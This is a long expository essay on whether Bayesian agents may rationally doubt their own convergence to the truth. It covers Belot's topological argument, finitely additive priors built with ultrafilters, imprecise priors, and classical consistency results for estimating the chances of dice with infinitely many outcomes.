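Cisewski and colleagues argue that the topological standard is self-defeating. According to *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, they attribute two conditions to Belot. The weaker forbids giving probability one to a meager set, and the stronger requires giving probability zero to every meager hypothesis.

We can test both conditions on the residual set of streams whose running frequency of 1s swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Under the stronger condition, an agent must be certain before seeing any data that the frequency will infinitely often exceed 0.99 and infinitely often drop below 0.01. If it then sees a million bits, half of them 1s, it must still be certain of this, because conditioning never lowers a probability of one. The condition is meant to curb overconfidence, but it requires an extreme opinion about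 an ordinary empirical matter.

The weaker condition requires only that the agent give some probability to the frequency having no limit, because the streams in which it has one form a meager set. This still excludes every agent who thinks that the order of the observations doesn't matter. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such an agent's prior is a mixture of coins with different biases, so the agent is certain that a limit exists. The condition would therefore make the uniform prior over a coin's bias irrational, although that prior is consistent at every bias. Taken literally, the condition excludes every countably additive prior, because each of them gives probability one to some meager set.

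This is a decisive objection to both conditions, but Belot doesn't need either of them. Nielsen and Stewart even credit him with suggesting the fair coin as a counterexample to the weaker condition. On their reading, he needs only the premise that it is sometimes permissible to doubt one's success, which doesn't require anyone to expect wild frequencies.

Topological size matters less to the argument under the weaker premise, though. Bayesianism equally forbids an agent who is certain that a coin is fair from doubting its own success, even though that agent's failure set is only countable. If modesty is reasonable in general, the size of the failure set is irrelevant. If it is reasonable only when failure is typical, then topological size does affect which beliefs are reasonable, and Huttegger's objection applies again.

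Cisewski and colleagues prefer to explain modesty through consensus. On their view, people with rival scientific opinions should respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes. Suppose that two agents divide their priors between a fair coin and Belot's list, but one gives R a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/1,000. If the data follow the first stream on the list for 20 bits, both agents' odds on R grow by a factor of at least 940,000. The first agent's probability for R rises above 0.99999 and the second's to almost 0.999. A third agent, sure of the coin, would stay at zero. By the consensus standard the third agent is the immodest one, although it is the only one of the three whose failure set is topologically small. This seems a better judgment than the topological one.

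But the two agents' agreement, like their success, fails on a topologically typical stream. Each new bit can at most double the odds on R, so when the first agent's odds rise from below even to even or higher, they are still below 2 to 1. The second agent's odds are always 999 times lower, so at that moment they are below 1 to 499. The first agent's odds rise this way infinitely often on a residual set of streams, so the two agents repeatedly disagree sharply on those streams. Both agents assign the set of such streams probability zero.

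### Doubting one's own prior

A Bayesian can also answer Belot with Skyrms's 1984 point that the measure in question is the agent's own degree of belief. An agent might want to change its prior, but it can't coherently keep the prior and doubt what the prior implies.

Belot agrees, but counts this against Bayesianism. Skyrms's reply cannot settle whether Belot is right to do so, because Skyrms assumes that the agent's state of mind is a prior.

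Belot argues this point in *Objectivity and Bias* with a game in the Garden of Eden. God tells you and a friend that you will each watch a binary sequence and guess whether its 0s and 1s are evenly split in the long run. Only one of you will get an evenly split sequence. Belot thinks that any normal person would look for the best available method and still expect that it might well fail, whereas a Bayesian has to give failure probability zero.

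Belot compares this with cases in which certainty of success is plainly a defect. Someone might try to learn a coin's denomination from its tosses while already sure it is a quarter. That person is certain of success, even though they would get the wrong answer for any other denomination. We can blame their prior, because someone with a more sensible prior would recognize that the problem is hopeless. In the Eden game, no prior allows the learner to recognize the difficulty, so Belot blames the theory.

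A Bayesian might hope to choose a prior that suits each question. Belot allows this in statistics but not in a theory of rationality. In his view, once you know that you will see a binary sequence, you must already have a prior that sums up your opinions, whatever question you are then asked. This is a fair demand, but it fits poorly with his 2013 argument, in which someone inspects the failure sets of several priors before adopting one. If a rational agent always has a prior, it is never in that position, and Skyrms's reply applies at every point in its life.

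Belot also concedes in the later essay that it is not clear why topological typicality should matter here. He defends it only by pointing to his earlier discussion and to the statisticians. Much of the essay doesn't depend on it, since the arguments that no method always succeeds, that every method has a better rival and that every failure set is infinite don't use the notion of a meager set. The difficulty also doesn't depend on the property being rare. Belot's example is the property a stream has if it starts with 0 and is evenly split, or starts with 1 and is not evenly split. Neither the streams that have this property nor the ones that lack it form a meager set, and no method always identifies it.

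### Counting, computing and flipping bits

Other notions of size are also independent of the agent's opinions. In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), Kevin Kelly used counting to raise a worry much like Belot's, that an agent can have probability one of reaching the truth and still fail on uncountably many streams. Counting requires no topology, but it is coarse. The agent with the coin and the list fails on uncountably many streams and succeeds on uncountably many, so the two sets count as equally large. An uncountable set can also be negligible both topologically and in probability, as is the set of streams built only from the pairs 00 and 11.

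Someone might care only about computable streams, which are those a program could generate. There are countably many of these, so every set of them is meager and all infinite sets of them have the same cardinality. *Effective category* can still distinguish some of these sets. A set of computable streams is effectively meager if it lies in a union of nowhere dense sets N₁, N₂, N₃, ... and a single program can take any n and any finite string and extend the string so that no stream beginning with it is in Nₙ. The set of all computable streams isn't effectively meager. If it were, we could keep extending one string by running the program for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., which would produce a computable stream outside every Nₙ. The set of eventually periodic streams is effectively meager, because a program can list them and extend any string with a bit that contradicts the n-th one. Effective category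 therefore distinguishes this set from the set of all other computable streams, which includes the binary digits of √2.

No stream is both 1-generic, which means typical in an effective topological sense, and Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, which means typical in an effective probabilistic sense. The frequency of 1s keeps oscillating on every 1-generic stream, whereas it tends to one half on every Martin-Löf random stream.

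Prevalence, by contrast, was designed to behave like probability without depending on a chosen measure. Jens Peter Reus Christensen introduced the idea in 1972 for a class of groups, which are sets with a well-behaved operation such as addition. We can add two streams bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so adding g to a stream flips that stream's bits wherever g has a 1. A Borel set S is *Haar null* if some probability measure gives probability zero to S and to every copy of S made by adding a fixed stream to all its members. Brian Hunt, Tim Sauer and James Yorke developed the same idea in 1992 for infinite-dimensional vector spaces, which have no useful counterpart of volume, and called the complements of these null sets *prevalent*.

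On Cantor space, the Haar null sets are exactly the Borel sets with fair-coin probability zero. If a Borel set S has fair-coin probability zero, so does every copy of S made by flipping a fixed selection of bits, because the flips leave a fair coin fair. For the converse, suppose a measure μ gives probability zero to every copy of S. Draw a stream y from μ and, independently, a stream x with a fair coin, and add them.

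1. For any fixed x, the sum belongs to S exactly when y belongs to the copy of S shifted by x. This has probability zero under μ, so overall the sum has probability zero of belonging to S.
2. For any fixed y, the sum is distributed like tosses of a fair coin, because y merely flips some of the bits of x. The probability that the sum belongs to S is therefore the fair-coin probability of S, which must be zero.

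The forever-swinging streams, which are residual but Haar null, are thus negligible in the sense of prevalence, as they are under the fair-coin measure. The failure set of Belot's agent is also Haar null, because it has probability zero under the agent's prior and half of that prior is a fair coin. Its size in the sense of prevalence therefore doesn't count against the agent.

Some Bayesians do worse. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands 1 a third of the time. When asked whether the frequency of 1s tends to one third, it always says yes. The table compares this agent's failures with those of the two agents asked about eventual periodicity.

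| Notion of size | What it depends on | Sure of a fair coin | Half coin, half list | Sure of a one-third coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinality | the set alone | countable | uncountable, like its successes | uncountable, like its successes |
| Category | which streams are close | meager | residual | residual |
| Prevalence | how streams add | Haar null | Haar null | prevalent |
| Agent's prior | the agent's opinions | probability zero | probability zero | probability zero |

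The third agent fails the prevalence test because it is dogmatic, and the other two pass. But prevalence singles out the fair coin only because bit-flipping is the chosen operation, and the recoding into blocks 00, 01 and 1 changes which sets count as negligible. So if invariance under recoding is a reason to prefer category to the fair coin, it is equally a reason to prefer category to prevalence.

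Robert Anderson and William Zame extended prevalence in 2001 to convex sets, whose members we can mix but not freely add. The set of all priors is convex, and on it prevalence and category disagree about R in another way. If r is an eventually periodic stream and z is a different stream, then on any line of priors along which probability moves steadily from z to r, at most one prior gives r probability zero. The priors that give r probability zero are therefore negligible in Anderson and Zame's sense. Since there are only countably many eventually periodic streams, every prior in some prevalent set gives each of them positive probability, whereas a topologically typical prior gives the whole set of them probability zero.

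### Premises and current positions

The argument from topological size against Bayesianism needs two premises. The first is that the topology of finite observations is the right one for the question. The second is that typical failure in that topology can make doubt reasonable even if nothing in the agent's evidence prompts it. The first premise is plausible when any binary stream might occur, but much less so when background knowledge has ruled out most of them. The second is hard to defend without appealing to cases like the Eden game, where the doubt seems to come from the difficulty of the task rather than from topological size. Those who reject topological size have to criticize the agent who is sure that the coin's bias is one third on other grounds, because that agent's own probabilities contain no sign of trouble. It would be enough to require consistency at every hypothesis about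 the coin, or responsiveness to shared evidence.

Recent work has not settled whether topological typicality is relevant, a question Zaffora Blando called divisive in 2024. *Convergence to the Truth* (2024, revised 2025) reviews and develops the tradition, going back to C. S. Peirce, of assessing methods by whether they converge to the truth across a range of possible scenarios. That tradition gives a reason to care about failure sets, but we still have to decide how to compare ranges of scenarios when no method succeeds in all of them. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, trace the dispute over immodesty to the axiom of countable additivity but do not take a side. Without that axiom, a prior can give a residual failure set positive probability, so an agent could have the doubts that Belot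 wants to permit.

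## Priors that allow for their own failure

Countable additivity requires that when countably many hypotheses exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. *Finite additivity* requires this only for finitely many hypotheses. The difference matters for hypotheses that no finite data can settle. Let Z be the hypothesis that the stream is eventually all zeros. If Z is true, either no 1 ever occurs or the last 1 falls at position 1, or 2, or 3, and so on. A fair coin gives each of these possibilities probability zero, so under countable additivity Z has probability zero too. More generally, countable additivity lets the probabilities of finite strings determine the probability of every Borel hypothesis. Without it, an agent can agree with the fair coin about every finite string and still give Z any probability from zero to one.

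Bruno de Finetti defended finitely additive priors with the example of a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. It seems permissible to think such a lottery fair. But if every ticket has the same positive probability, the probabilities add up to infinity, and if every ticket has probability zero, countable additivity implies that the probability of any ticket winning is also zero. A finitely additive prior can give each ticket probability zero and still give probability one to some ticket winning. Critics reply that someone with this prior should be willing to promise, for free, a dollar if ticket 1 wins, another if ticket 2 wins, and so on, and that all these promises together are certain to lose a dollar. But no finite set of these promises is certain to lose money, and de Finetti's definition of coherence only rules out certain losses from finitely many bets.

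### An agent that expects never to find out

Suppose we toss a fair coin n times and then write zeros forever. Call the resulting probability measure μₙ. It agrees with the fair coin on all strings of up to n bits, and it gives Z probability one. We would like to let n go to infinity, but the probabilities of some hypotheses don't converge. For example, when n is large, the probability under μₙ that the last 1 falls at an even position is close to 2/3 if n is even and close to 1/3 if n is odd.

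An *ultrafilter* resolves such cases. It sorts the sets of whole numbers into large and small ones. For any set, either the set or its complement is large, but not both. Any two large sets have a large overlap, every set that contains a large set is large, and finite sets are small. (The proof that ultrafilters like this exist uses a weak form of the axiom of choice and gives no explicit example.) We then define μ(A) as the number x such that, for every ε > 0, μₙ(A) is within ε of x for a large set of n. In the example, μ gives 2/3 if the set of even numbers is large and 1/3 if the set of odd numbers is.

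The result is a finitely additive prior that gives every finite string the same probability as a fair coin does and gives Z probability one. An agent with this prior is sure that there will be a last 1 and, for any given date, is sure that the last 1 comes later.

Suppose an agent splits its prior equally between μ and the fair coin. Both give every string of n bits the probability 2⁻ⁿ, so no data can shift weight between them, and the agent's probability for Z stays at one half forever. Since Z is either true or false, the agent fails to converge to the truth on every stream, and it knows this in advance.

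Lévy's theorem doesn't apply here because its proof begins with a hypothesis C that finitely many bits decide and that probably agrees with Z. This agent has no such C. If C has probability c under the coin, it also has probability c under μ. C and Z then differ with probability c in the coin half, where Z is false, and with probability 1 − c in the other half, where Z is true. Overall, they differ with probability one half, whatever C we choose.

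### Elga's reply and its extension

In *Bayesian Humility*, a reply to Belot, Elga (2016) argued that a Bayesian who rejects countable additivity can count even extreme humility as permissible. He added that dropping this axiom does not make Bayesianism any more vulnerable to the charge of being too subjective. In his example, an agent considers whether the limiting frequency of 1s is 0.9. According to *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021), that agent has probability one of becoming certain of the wrong answer.

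We can build a prior with this property from two coins. In the first half of the prior, the first n tosses come from a fair coin and all later ones from a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9. In the second half, the order of the coins is reversed. We again use an ultrafilter to let n go to infinity. If the frequency of 1s tends to 0.9, the data look more and more like the second half of the prior, where the limiting frequency is 0.5, so the agent becomes certain that the limit is not 0.9. Similarly, if the frequency tends to 0.5, the agent becomes certain that the limit is 0.9.

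The agent's probability of being more than 99 percent confident in the wrong answer after a million bits is still below 1/100, because its present probabilities are averages of the probabilities it expects to have then. The same bound holds after any number of bits, so although the agent is sure that its permanent error will begin at some time, its probability that the error has begun by any given time never exceeds 1/100.

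Cisewski and colleagues disputed the details of Elga's proofs and offered a version in which the posterior always stays at one half, as it does for Z. They also objected that the example's prior is modest about only one hypothesis. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* replies that one such prior is enough if Belot's premise is only that modesty is sometimes permissible. It then gives two constructions that go further.

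The first construction uses the fact that any two residual sets have a residual overlap, so some ultrafilter on the set of streams counts every residual set as large. Giving the large sets probability one and the rest zero yields a finitely additive prior, U. An agent that mixes U with an ordinary prior gives positive probability to each of its residual failure sets. The second construction takes any assignment of probabilities to finite strings and extends it to a prior that gives every residual set probability one, so an agent can be modest whatever its opinions about finite data.

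### Certainty in a falsehood

Gong and colleagues object that modesty of this kind can be worthless. They call a stream *deceptive* for a hypothesis if the agent's posterior converges to certainty in the wrong answer. Even ordinary priors have deceptive streams. For example, an agent that is sure the frequency of 1s has a limit stays sure even on a stream where it has none. But that agent gives such streams probability zero, whereas the modest priors can give deceptive streams positive probability.

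In the first construction, the prior puts 90 percent on a fair coin and 10 percent on U. The hypothesis that the frequency of 1s swings forever between 0 and 1 has probability zero under the coin and one under U. Because U gives every set probability zero or one, there is a single stream x whose initial segments all have probability one under U, although x itself has probability zero. If the first ten bits match x, the agent's probability for the hypothesis rises above 0.99. At the first mismatch it drops to zero and stays there, because only the coin's part of the prior is left. The agent is sure from the start that a mismatch will come, so it gives a probability of 0.1 to ending up certain that the frequency does not swing when it does.

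Gong and colleagues argue that the agent's initial doubt doesn't affect what it does. Once it is certain, it makes the same decisions as an agent that never had the doubt, and it can't tell whether its certainty is correct. The doubt also disappears after the mismatch, because the agent then has the posterior of a fair-coin agent, which is certain of success on every question.

This is a strong objection to Elga's example and to the first construction, but not to the agent that stays at one half, which never becomes certain of anything false about Z. Gong and colleagues call that kind of failure indecisive. They also discuss mixtures of an ordinary prior with a modest one that agrees with it on all finite strings. Such a mixture does rather well on Belot's own question. Suppose an agent gives 99 percent of its prior to the mixture of a coin and a list from Belot's example, and the other 1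 percent to a prior that agrees with that mixture on every finite string but gives residual sets probability one. Its probability that the stream is eventually periodic is always 0.99 times that of Belot's agent. It responds to evidence almost exactly as Belot's agent does, and it has a probability of 0.99 of meeting Belot's standard. With the remaining probability of 0.01, it will change its answer infinitely often, so it is never permanently confident of a falsehood.

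This seems to be just the attitude that Belot wanted to permit. The drawback is that after any data, the agent still gives a probability of exactly 0.01 to changing its answer forever, whereas a person's doubts about a hard problem usually grow or shrink as the work goes on. Gong and colleagues raise the same complaint about the question of swinging frequencies, since all observations are irrelevant to it under such a mixture.

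### Doubting that there is a law, and doubting that one can find it

Pomatto and Sandroni (2018), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, distinguish two kinds of skepticism about induction: doubt that data can determine whether a universal law of nature exists, and doubt that an investigator can identify the true law if there is one. They characterize both with new axioms for subjective probability and relate them to countable additivity.

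The priors built from μ illustrate the distinction if we count each eventually-zero stream as a possible law. The agent that mixes μ with a fair coin will never learn whether the stream follows one of these laws. An agent whose prior is μ alone is certain that it does, but gives each particular law probability zero, however much data it sees. Countable additivity rules out the second agent, because it requires anyone certain that one of countably many laws holds to give at least one of them positive probability. It also requires them to be certain that their posterior will concentrate on the true law.

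Cory Juhl and Kevin Kelly argued in 1994 that countable additivity is more than a technical convenience. In a passage quoted by Khan and colleagues, they call it "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" that needs close philosophical scrutiny. The two agents are evidence for this view, because an axiom about infinite sums settles what seems a substantial question, whether an investigator may doubt that science will find the true law.

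Pomatto and Sandroni also point out that some merely finitely additive priors still assign probability one to success on a hard inference problem, so the worry about immodesty remains. Nielsen and Stewart reply that the important point is that other such priors do not. This is a good answer to Belot, but it doesn't settle which of the permitted priors an investigator should have.

### A parliament of priors

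One can also keep countable additivity and give up the assumption that an agent has a single prior. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, represents an agent by a set of priors. The agent favors a hypothesis only when it is favored under every prior, and updates by conditioning each one. He compares the set to a parliament, which can legitimately hold powers that no single member should have. He argues that the agent can be modest even though each prior is immodest.

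An agent with a set of priors can succeed in two senses. Each prior might eventually settle on the right side of one half, or, more strictly, all of them might settle by some common time. Suppose the set contains every prior that gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to the periodic streams, with some weight on each periodic stream. If the stream is all zeros, each prior eventually favors periodicity. But after any number of zeros, some priors still favor the coin because they gave so little weight to periodic streams that begin with that many zeros. This agent therefore fails in the stricter sense, which is the one Weatherson adopts.

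That agent is a poor model of open-mindedness, because no data could make all its priors favor periodicity. Weatherson therefore constructs another, starting with one open-minded prior that puts half its weight on a fair coin and half on the periodic streams. He then takes a countable list of nonperiodic streams on which this prior keeps switching between favoring and disfavoring periodicity. The new agent's set contains every prior that gives half its weight to the open-minded prior and divides the other half among the listed streams.

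A prior that gives one of these streams positive weight will eventually lead to the correct answer, "not periodic", on that stream. But the set also contains priors that put all the weight they give the list on a different stream. Once the data rule that other stream out, these priors behave like the original open-minded prior, and their answers keep changing forever. The agent therefore fails on every stream on the list, under either definition of success. Since every prior in the set gives a probability of one half to the stream being on the list, the agent expects to fail with a probability of at least one half. It can still respond to evidence. If the data repeat some block twice and begin to repeat it a third time, they rule out the whole list, and all the priors then match the open-minded one.

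Weatherson concedes that this modesty is fragile. Once the data have ruled out the list, the set has collapsed to a single prior, which assigns probability 1 to success. The agent is therefore never modest while it thinks the stream is probably periodic. It is also modest about only this one question, and its priors would not be sensible to adopt. Weatherson offers this example as proof that open-mindedness and modesty are consistent for agents of this kind, though not for an agent with a single countably additive prior.

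### Which guarantees survive without the axiom

A prior that is not countably additive can allow for its own failure, but it need not. In *Convergence to the Truth Without Countable Additivity* (2021), Michael Nielsen asked which finitely additive priors still guarantee learning. He studied *almost-uniform convergence*, which requires that for every ε > 0 there be an event with probability below ε outside which the posterior converges uniformly. This means that, for any chosen accuracy, there is a single date by which the posterior is that accurate on all streams outside the event. If the prior is countably additive, almost-sure convergence implies almost-uniform convergence by Egorov's theorem.

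Nielsen claimed that a prior has this property if and only if it meets two conditions:

- *Approximation*: for every hypothesis, some hypothesis that finitely many bits decide is as likely as we like to agree with it. The agent that stays at one half about Z violates this condition.
- *Countable additivity on conditional hitting times*: the probability that the posterior for a hypothesis ever exceeds a given threshold is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that it does so within n bits.

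Khan and colleagues confirm that both conditions are necessary, but show that they are not sufficient.

Nielsen's proof makes two choices in the wrong order. Given a hypothesis A, a probability ε and an accuracy δ, it picks a finitely decidable C whose probability of differing from A is below εδ/2. The second condition then implies that the posterior probability of a difference ever exceeds δ with probability below ε/2. The exceptional event consists of the streams on which A and C differ or this posterior probability ever exceeds δ. It has probability below ε, and outside it the error is at most δ once the data have decided C. These steps are correct, but the event depends on δ, while almost-uniform convergence needs one event that works for every δ.

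Countable additivity makes the repair easy. We find exceptional events for δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with probabilities below ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, and their union has probability below ε. Without countable additivity, the union might have probability one, just as Z has probability one under μ even though each position for the last 1 has probability zero.

The counterexample turns this gap into a prior. The question is whether the stream contains at least two 1s. Under one part of the prior, which is countably additive, the first 1 falls at position k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The remaining bits are then fair coin tosses with probability ηₖ, and all zeros otherwise. The other part assigns probability 1 to the stream containing exactly one 1 and, for every n, probability 1 to that 1 coming after position n. When the first 1 appears at position k, the agent's probability of a second is exactly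 ηₖ. If no second 1 ever comes, ηₖ is the agent's error at that time, and the error shrinks toward zero as more zeros arrive.

For k = 1 to 8, the values of ηₖ are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/5. ηₖ depends only on how many times 2 divides k, so each value occurs infinitely often. Khan and colleagues choose the ultrafilter used in the second part of the prior so that, for any threshold r > 0, the positions with ηₖ ≤ r form a large set, but every large set contains infinitely many positions with the same value of ηₖ.

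The first property ensures Nielsen's second condition, which concerns one threshold at a time. The second property rules out almost-uniform convergence. If an exceptional event has a small enough probability, then for a large set of positions k, the stream whose only 1 is at k lies outside the event. Infinitely many of these positions have the same ηₖ, say 1/4. Whatever date we choose, one of these positions comes later, and the error on its stream is 1/4 when the 1 appears, so convergence outside the event is not uniform.

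The agent loses very little in practice. For any single error bound, it can still name a date and be 99 percent sure that its error will stay within the bound after that date. But it cannot be 99 percent sure that its error will stay within every bound after the date named for that bound. The valid part of Nielsen's proof and Khan and colleagues' proof of the converse together show that Nielsen's two conditions are equivalent to the weaker guarantee, which covers each bound separately.

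If the values ηₖ tend to zero in the ordinary sense, the same construction does converge almost uniformly, so finite additivity alone does not prevent such convergence. Khan and colleagues use this to reprove Nielsen's theorem that uncountably many merely finitely additive priors converge almost uniformly. Nielsen's own proof needed priors that agree with the fair coin on every open set but differ from it elsewhere, and no such priors exist. Khan and colleagues also reprove his claim that some priors satisfy the approximation condition but violate the hitting-time condition. They leave open whether a prior can satisfy the hitting-time condition but violate the approximation condition, and whether the two conditions together always imply almost-sure convergence, though their counterexample does converge almost surely.

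They also give a simpler construction, in which an agent violates countable additivity but is still certain of converging to the truth about every Borel hypothesis. The agent assigns probability 3/4 to the stream containing exactly one 1, but its probabilities for the possible positions of that 1 add up to only 1/4. After any finite data, its posterior for a hypothesis equals a countably additive agent's posterior for either the same hypothesis or one that differs only in whether it includes the stream of all zeros. It is still an open problem which priors guarantee almost-sure convergence, and what must be added to Nielsen's conditions to guarantee almost-uniform convergence.

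## Estimating the chances of a process with infinitely many outcomes

Long before Belot's argument, statisticians found a conflict between probability and topology in a different problem, where the agent has to learn the chances that generate the data. They also found priors that avoid the conflict.

Someone rolls a die repeatedly. The rolls are independent, and outcome k has a fixed but unknown chance θₖ. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) considers both an ordinary die and an "infinite die", which can land on any positive whole number. A hypothesis θ is a complete list of chances, and two hypotheses are close if they assign nearly the same chances to outcomes 1 through n for some large n.

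For the infinite die, consistency at θ means that if θ is true, then for every k and every ε > 0, the posterior probability that the first k chances are all within ε of their true values tends to 1 with probability one. The failure set now consists of hypotheses rather than streams.

### Doob's theorem and the finite die

In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that the hypotheses at which a prior is inconsistent have probability zero under that prior. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The idea is to draw θ from the prior and then roll the die forever. With probability one, the long-run frequency of each outcome equals its chance, so the infinite sequence of rolls determines θ. The rolls therefore determine the answer to any question about θ, and by the argument behind Lévy's theorem the posterior converges to that answer with probability one. If the prior gave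 positive probability to hypotheses at which convergence can fail, convergence would fail with positive probability in the experiment as a whole, which is a contradiction.

The theorem holds for almost any model with independent observations in which different hypotheses imply different chances, but it does not identify the exceptional hypotheses. Miller grants this but defends the theorem for models with finitely many parameters. In those models, one can choose a prior whose density is positive everywhere, so that the failure set has zero volume.

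For a die with finitely many sides, we can say exactly where a prior succeeds. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed in 1963 that a prior is consistent at θ if and only if θ is in its *support*, meaning that every neighborhood of θ has positive prior probability. After n rolls, the likelihood of a rival θ′ is typically about e^(−nD) times that of the true θ, where

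D = θ₁ log(θ₁/θ′₁) + θ₂ log(θ₂/θ′₂) + …

is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of θ′ from θ. With finitely many outcomes, D is close to zero whenever θ′ is close enough to θ. Nearby hypotheses therefore lose likelihood more slowly than distant ones, and eventually outweigh them however little prior weight they started with.

According to *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990), if the prior spreads its weight evenly enough, the posterior concentrates near the observed frequencies on every sequence of rolls, not just with probability one.

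### How hypotheses near the truth can lose

With infinitely many outcomes, D can be infinite no matter how close θ′ is to θ. Let the true distribution P give outcome k the chance (1/4)(3/4)ᵏ⁻¹, so that rolls average 4. Let Pₘ be the same distribution with outcomes above m removed and the remaining chances scaled up to add to 1. For large m, Pₘ is very close to P. But a single roll above m rules out Pₘ, and under P such a roll eventually occurs with probability 1.

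A false distribution Q gives outcome k the chance (3/4)(1/4)ᵏ⁻¹, so its rolls average 4/3. A roll of k favors P over Q by a factor of 3ᵏ⁻², so n rolls that average 4 favor P by a factor of 9ⁿ. An agent gives half of its prior to Q and divides the other half among P₁, P₂, P₃, … in proportion to 1/2², 1/2⁴, 1/2⁸, …, with the exponent doubling each time. Every neighborhood of P contains all the Pₘ from some m onward, so it has positive prior probability.

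Suppose the first 20 rolls average 4 and the highest is 12. The likelihood of P is then about 10¹⁹ times that of Q. But the roll of 12 rules out P₁ to P₁₁, and the remaining Pₘ have a total prior weight below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, so the agent's odds on Q are more than 10¹²⁰⁰ to 1. More data will not help, because the highest of n rolls is typically around log n / log(4/3), which leaves the surviving Pₘ with a prior weight of roughly 2 to the power −n²·⁴. This weight shrinks much faster than the likelihood ratio, about 9ⁿ, grows, so with probability one the agent becomes certain of Q.

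If the agent instead gives the Pₘ weights in proportion to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the outcome reverses. After the same 20 rolls, the survivors still have 1/2,048 of their original half, and the odds in their favor are more than 10¹⁵ to 1. As the highest roll increases, only Pₘ closer and closer to P survive, so this prior is consistent at P. The two priors have the same support and differ only in how fast their weight declines toward the truth.

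Freedman proved that if the true distribution has infinitely many possible outcomes, then for any false distribution there is a prior that gives positive weight to every neighborhood of the truth but, with probability one, leads the agent to become certain of the false distribution. He also constructed a prior with full support that is consistent only on a meager set of hypotheses. He explains that the agent has seen only finitely many outcomes but must draw conclusions about infinitely many, so "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails" can be disastrous.

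### Failure for typical priors

Building a prior like the one in Freedman's 1963 example requires knowing the truth that the prior will miss. Critics therefore dismissed the example as an unlucky accident, as Kleijn (2016) recounts in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*. Freedman answered in 1965 by proving that this kind of failure is topologically typical. For a residual set of pairs (θ, prior), where θ is the true hypothesis, the posterior never settles. The expected posterior probability of every non-empty open set of hypotheses, however far from θ, comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often as data accumulate.

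The proof uses the same mechanism. Fix U, a margin ε and a number N.

1. Start with any pair. A slight change to θ gives every outcome a positive chance.
2. A slight change to the prior turns it into a finite list of hypotheses that each exclude some outcome, plus a tiny weight on one hypothesis in U that excludes nothing.
3. Under the new θ every outcome eventually occurs, so the data rule out everything except the hypothesis in U. After some number of rolls greater than N, the expected posterior probability of U exceeds 1 − ε.
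4. This stays true if we change θ or the prior again by a small enough amount, because finitely many possible results account for almost all the probability after a fixed number of rolls. The pairs for which it is false therefore form a nowhere dense set.
5. Countably many choices of U, ε and N are enough, so the exceptional pairs are meager.

Belot points out that typical priors also have full support. A typical prior therefore excludes no region of hypotheses, yet it is consistent only on a meager set. By Doob's theorem, an agent with that prior gives this meager set probability one. This doesn't contradict the result that typical priors give any fixed meager set probability zero, because here the meager set varies with the prior.

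The second step of the proof shows that "typical" is a weak requirement. The weight on the hypothesis in U can be as small as we like, and two priors that differ only by a weight of 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ are extremely close in the topology on priors. But a weight that small can determine where the posterior ends up, and therefore whether the prior is consistent.

### Breaking a stick

Freedman's 1963 paper also contains a remedy, the *tail-free* priors. Diaconis and Freedman describe the simplest kind as breaking a stick of length 1. The first piece is a random fraction S₁ of the stick and has length θ₁. The second is a random fraction S₂ of what remains and has length θ₂, and so on. The fractions are independent, and each has a positive probability of falling in any given interval between 0 and 1. Their expected values add up to infinity, so nothing is left of the stick in the end.

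Such a prior is consistent at every hypothesis because it splits the problem into separate coin problems. The fraction S₁ is the chance that a roll is 1, S₂ is the chance that a roll is 2 given that it is not 1, and so on. The likelihood of the data is a product of one factor per fraction, so the fractions remain independent in the posterior. To learn S₂, the agent needs only the rolls above 1, which act as tosses of a coin that lands "2" or "higher". The result for finite dice then applies to each fraction, and the first k fractions determine the chances of the first k outcomes.

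For example, if the fractions are uniformly distributed, an agent that sees 5 ones and 4 twos in 20 rolls estimates S₁ at 6/22 and S₂ at 5/17. It therefore estimates θ₂ at (16/22) × (5/17), or about 0.21. A surprisingly high roll affects these estimates no more than any other roll above 2.

An agent with definite opinions about the first hundred outcomes can keep them and use stick-breaking only for the rest. Diaconis and Freedman note that this method can approximate any prior by one that is consistent everywhere. The everywhere-consistent priors are thus dense but meager, much as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. Although a typical prior fails at typical hypotheses, a well-chosen one succeeds at every hypothesis. This is the main difference from the question about eventually periodic streams, where every prior has a non-empty failure set. Here topological size is a reason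 to choose a prior carefully, not a reason to do without one. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates* (Fabius, 1964) extended most of Freedman's results to distributions on the interval from 0 to 1.

### Schwartz's condition

Lorraine Schwartz's *On Bayes Procedures* (1965) gives a more general remedy with two conditions. First, for every δ > 0, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is below δ. Second, there must be statistical tests that distinguish the truth from all hypotheses outside a given neighborhood of it, with error probabilities that tend to zero uniformly. For the infinite die, one can get such tests by comparing observed frequencies with the true chances of the first k outcomes. If both conditions hold, the posterior probability of the neighborhood tends to 1 with probability one.

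The tests imply that, for some r > 0, the average likelihood of the hypotheses outside the neighborhood eventually falls below e^(−rn) times the likelihood of the truth. Some set of hypotheses with very small divergence has prior weight w > 0, and this set eventually contributes at least w × e^(−rn/2) times the likelihood of the truth. The odds against the neighborhood are then at most about e^(−rn/2)/w, which tends to zero as n grows, however small w is.

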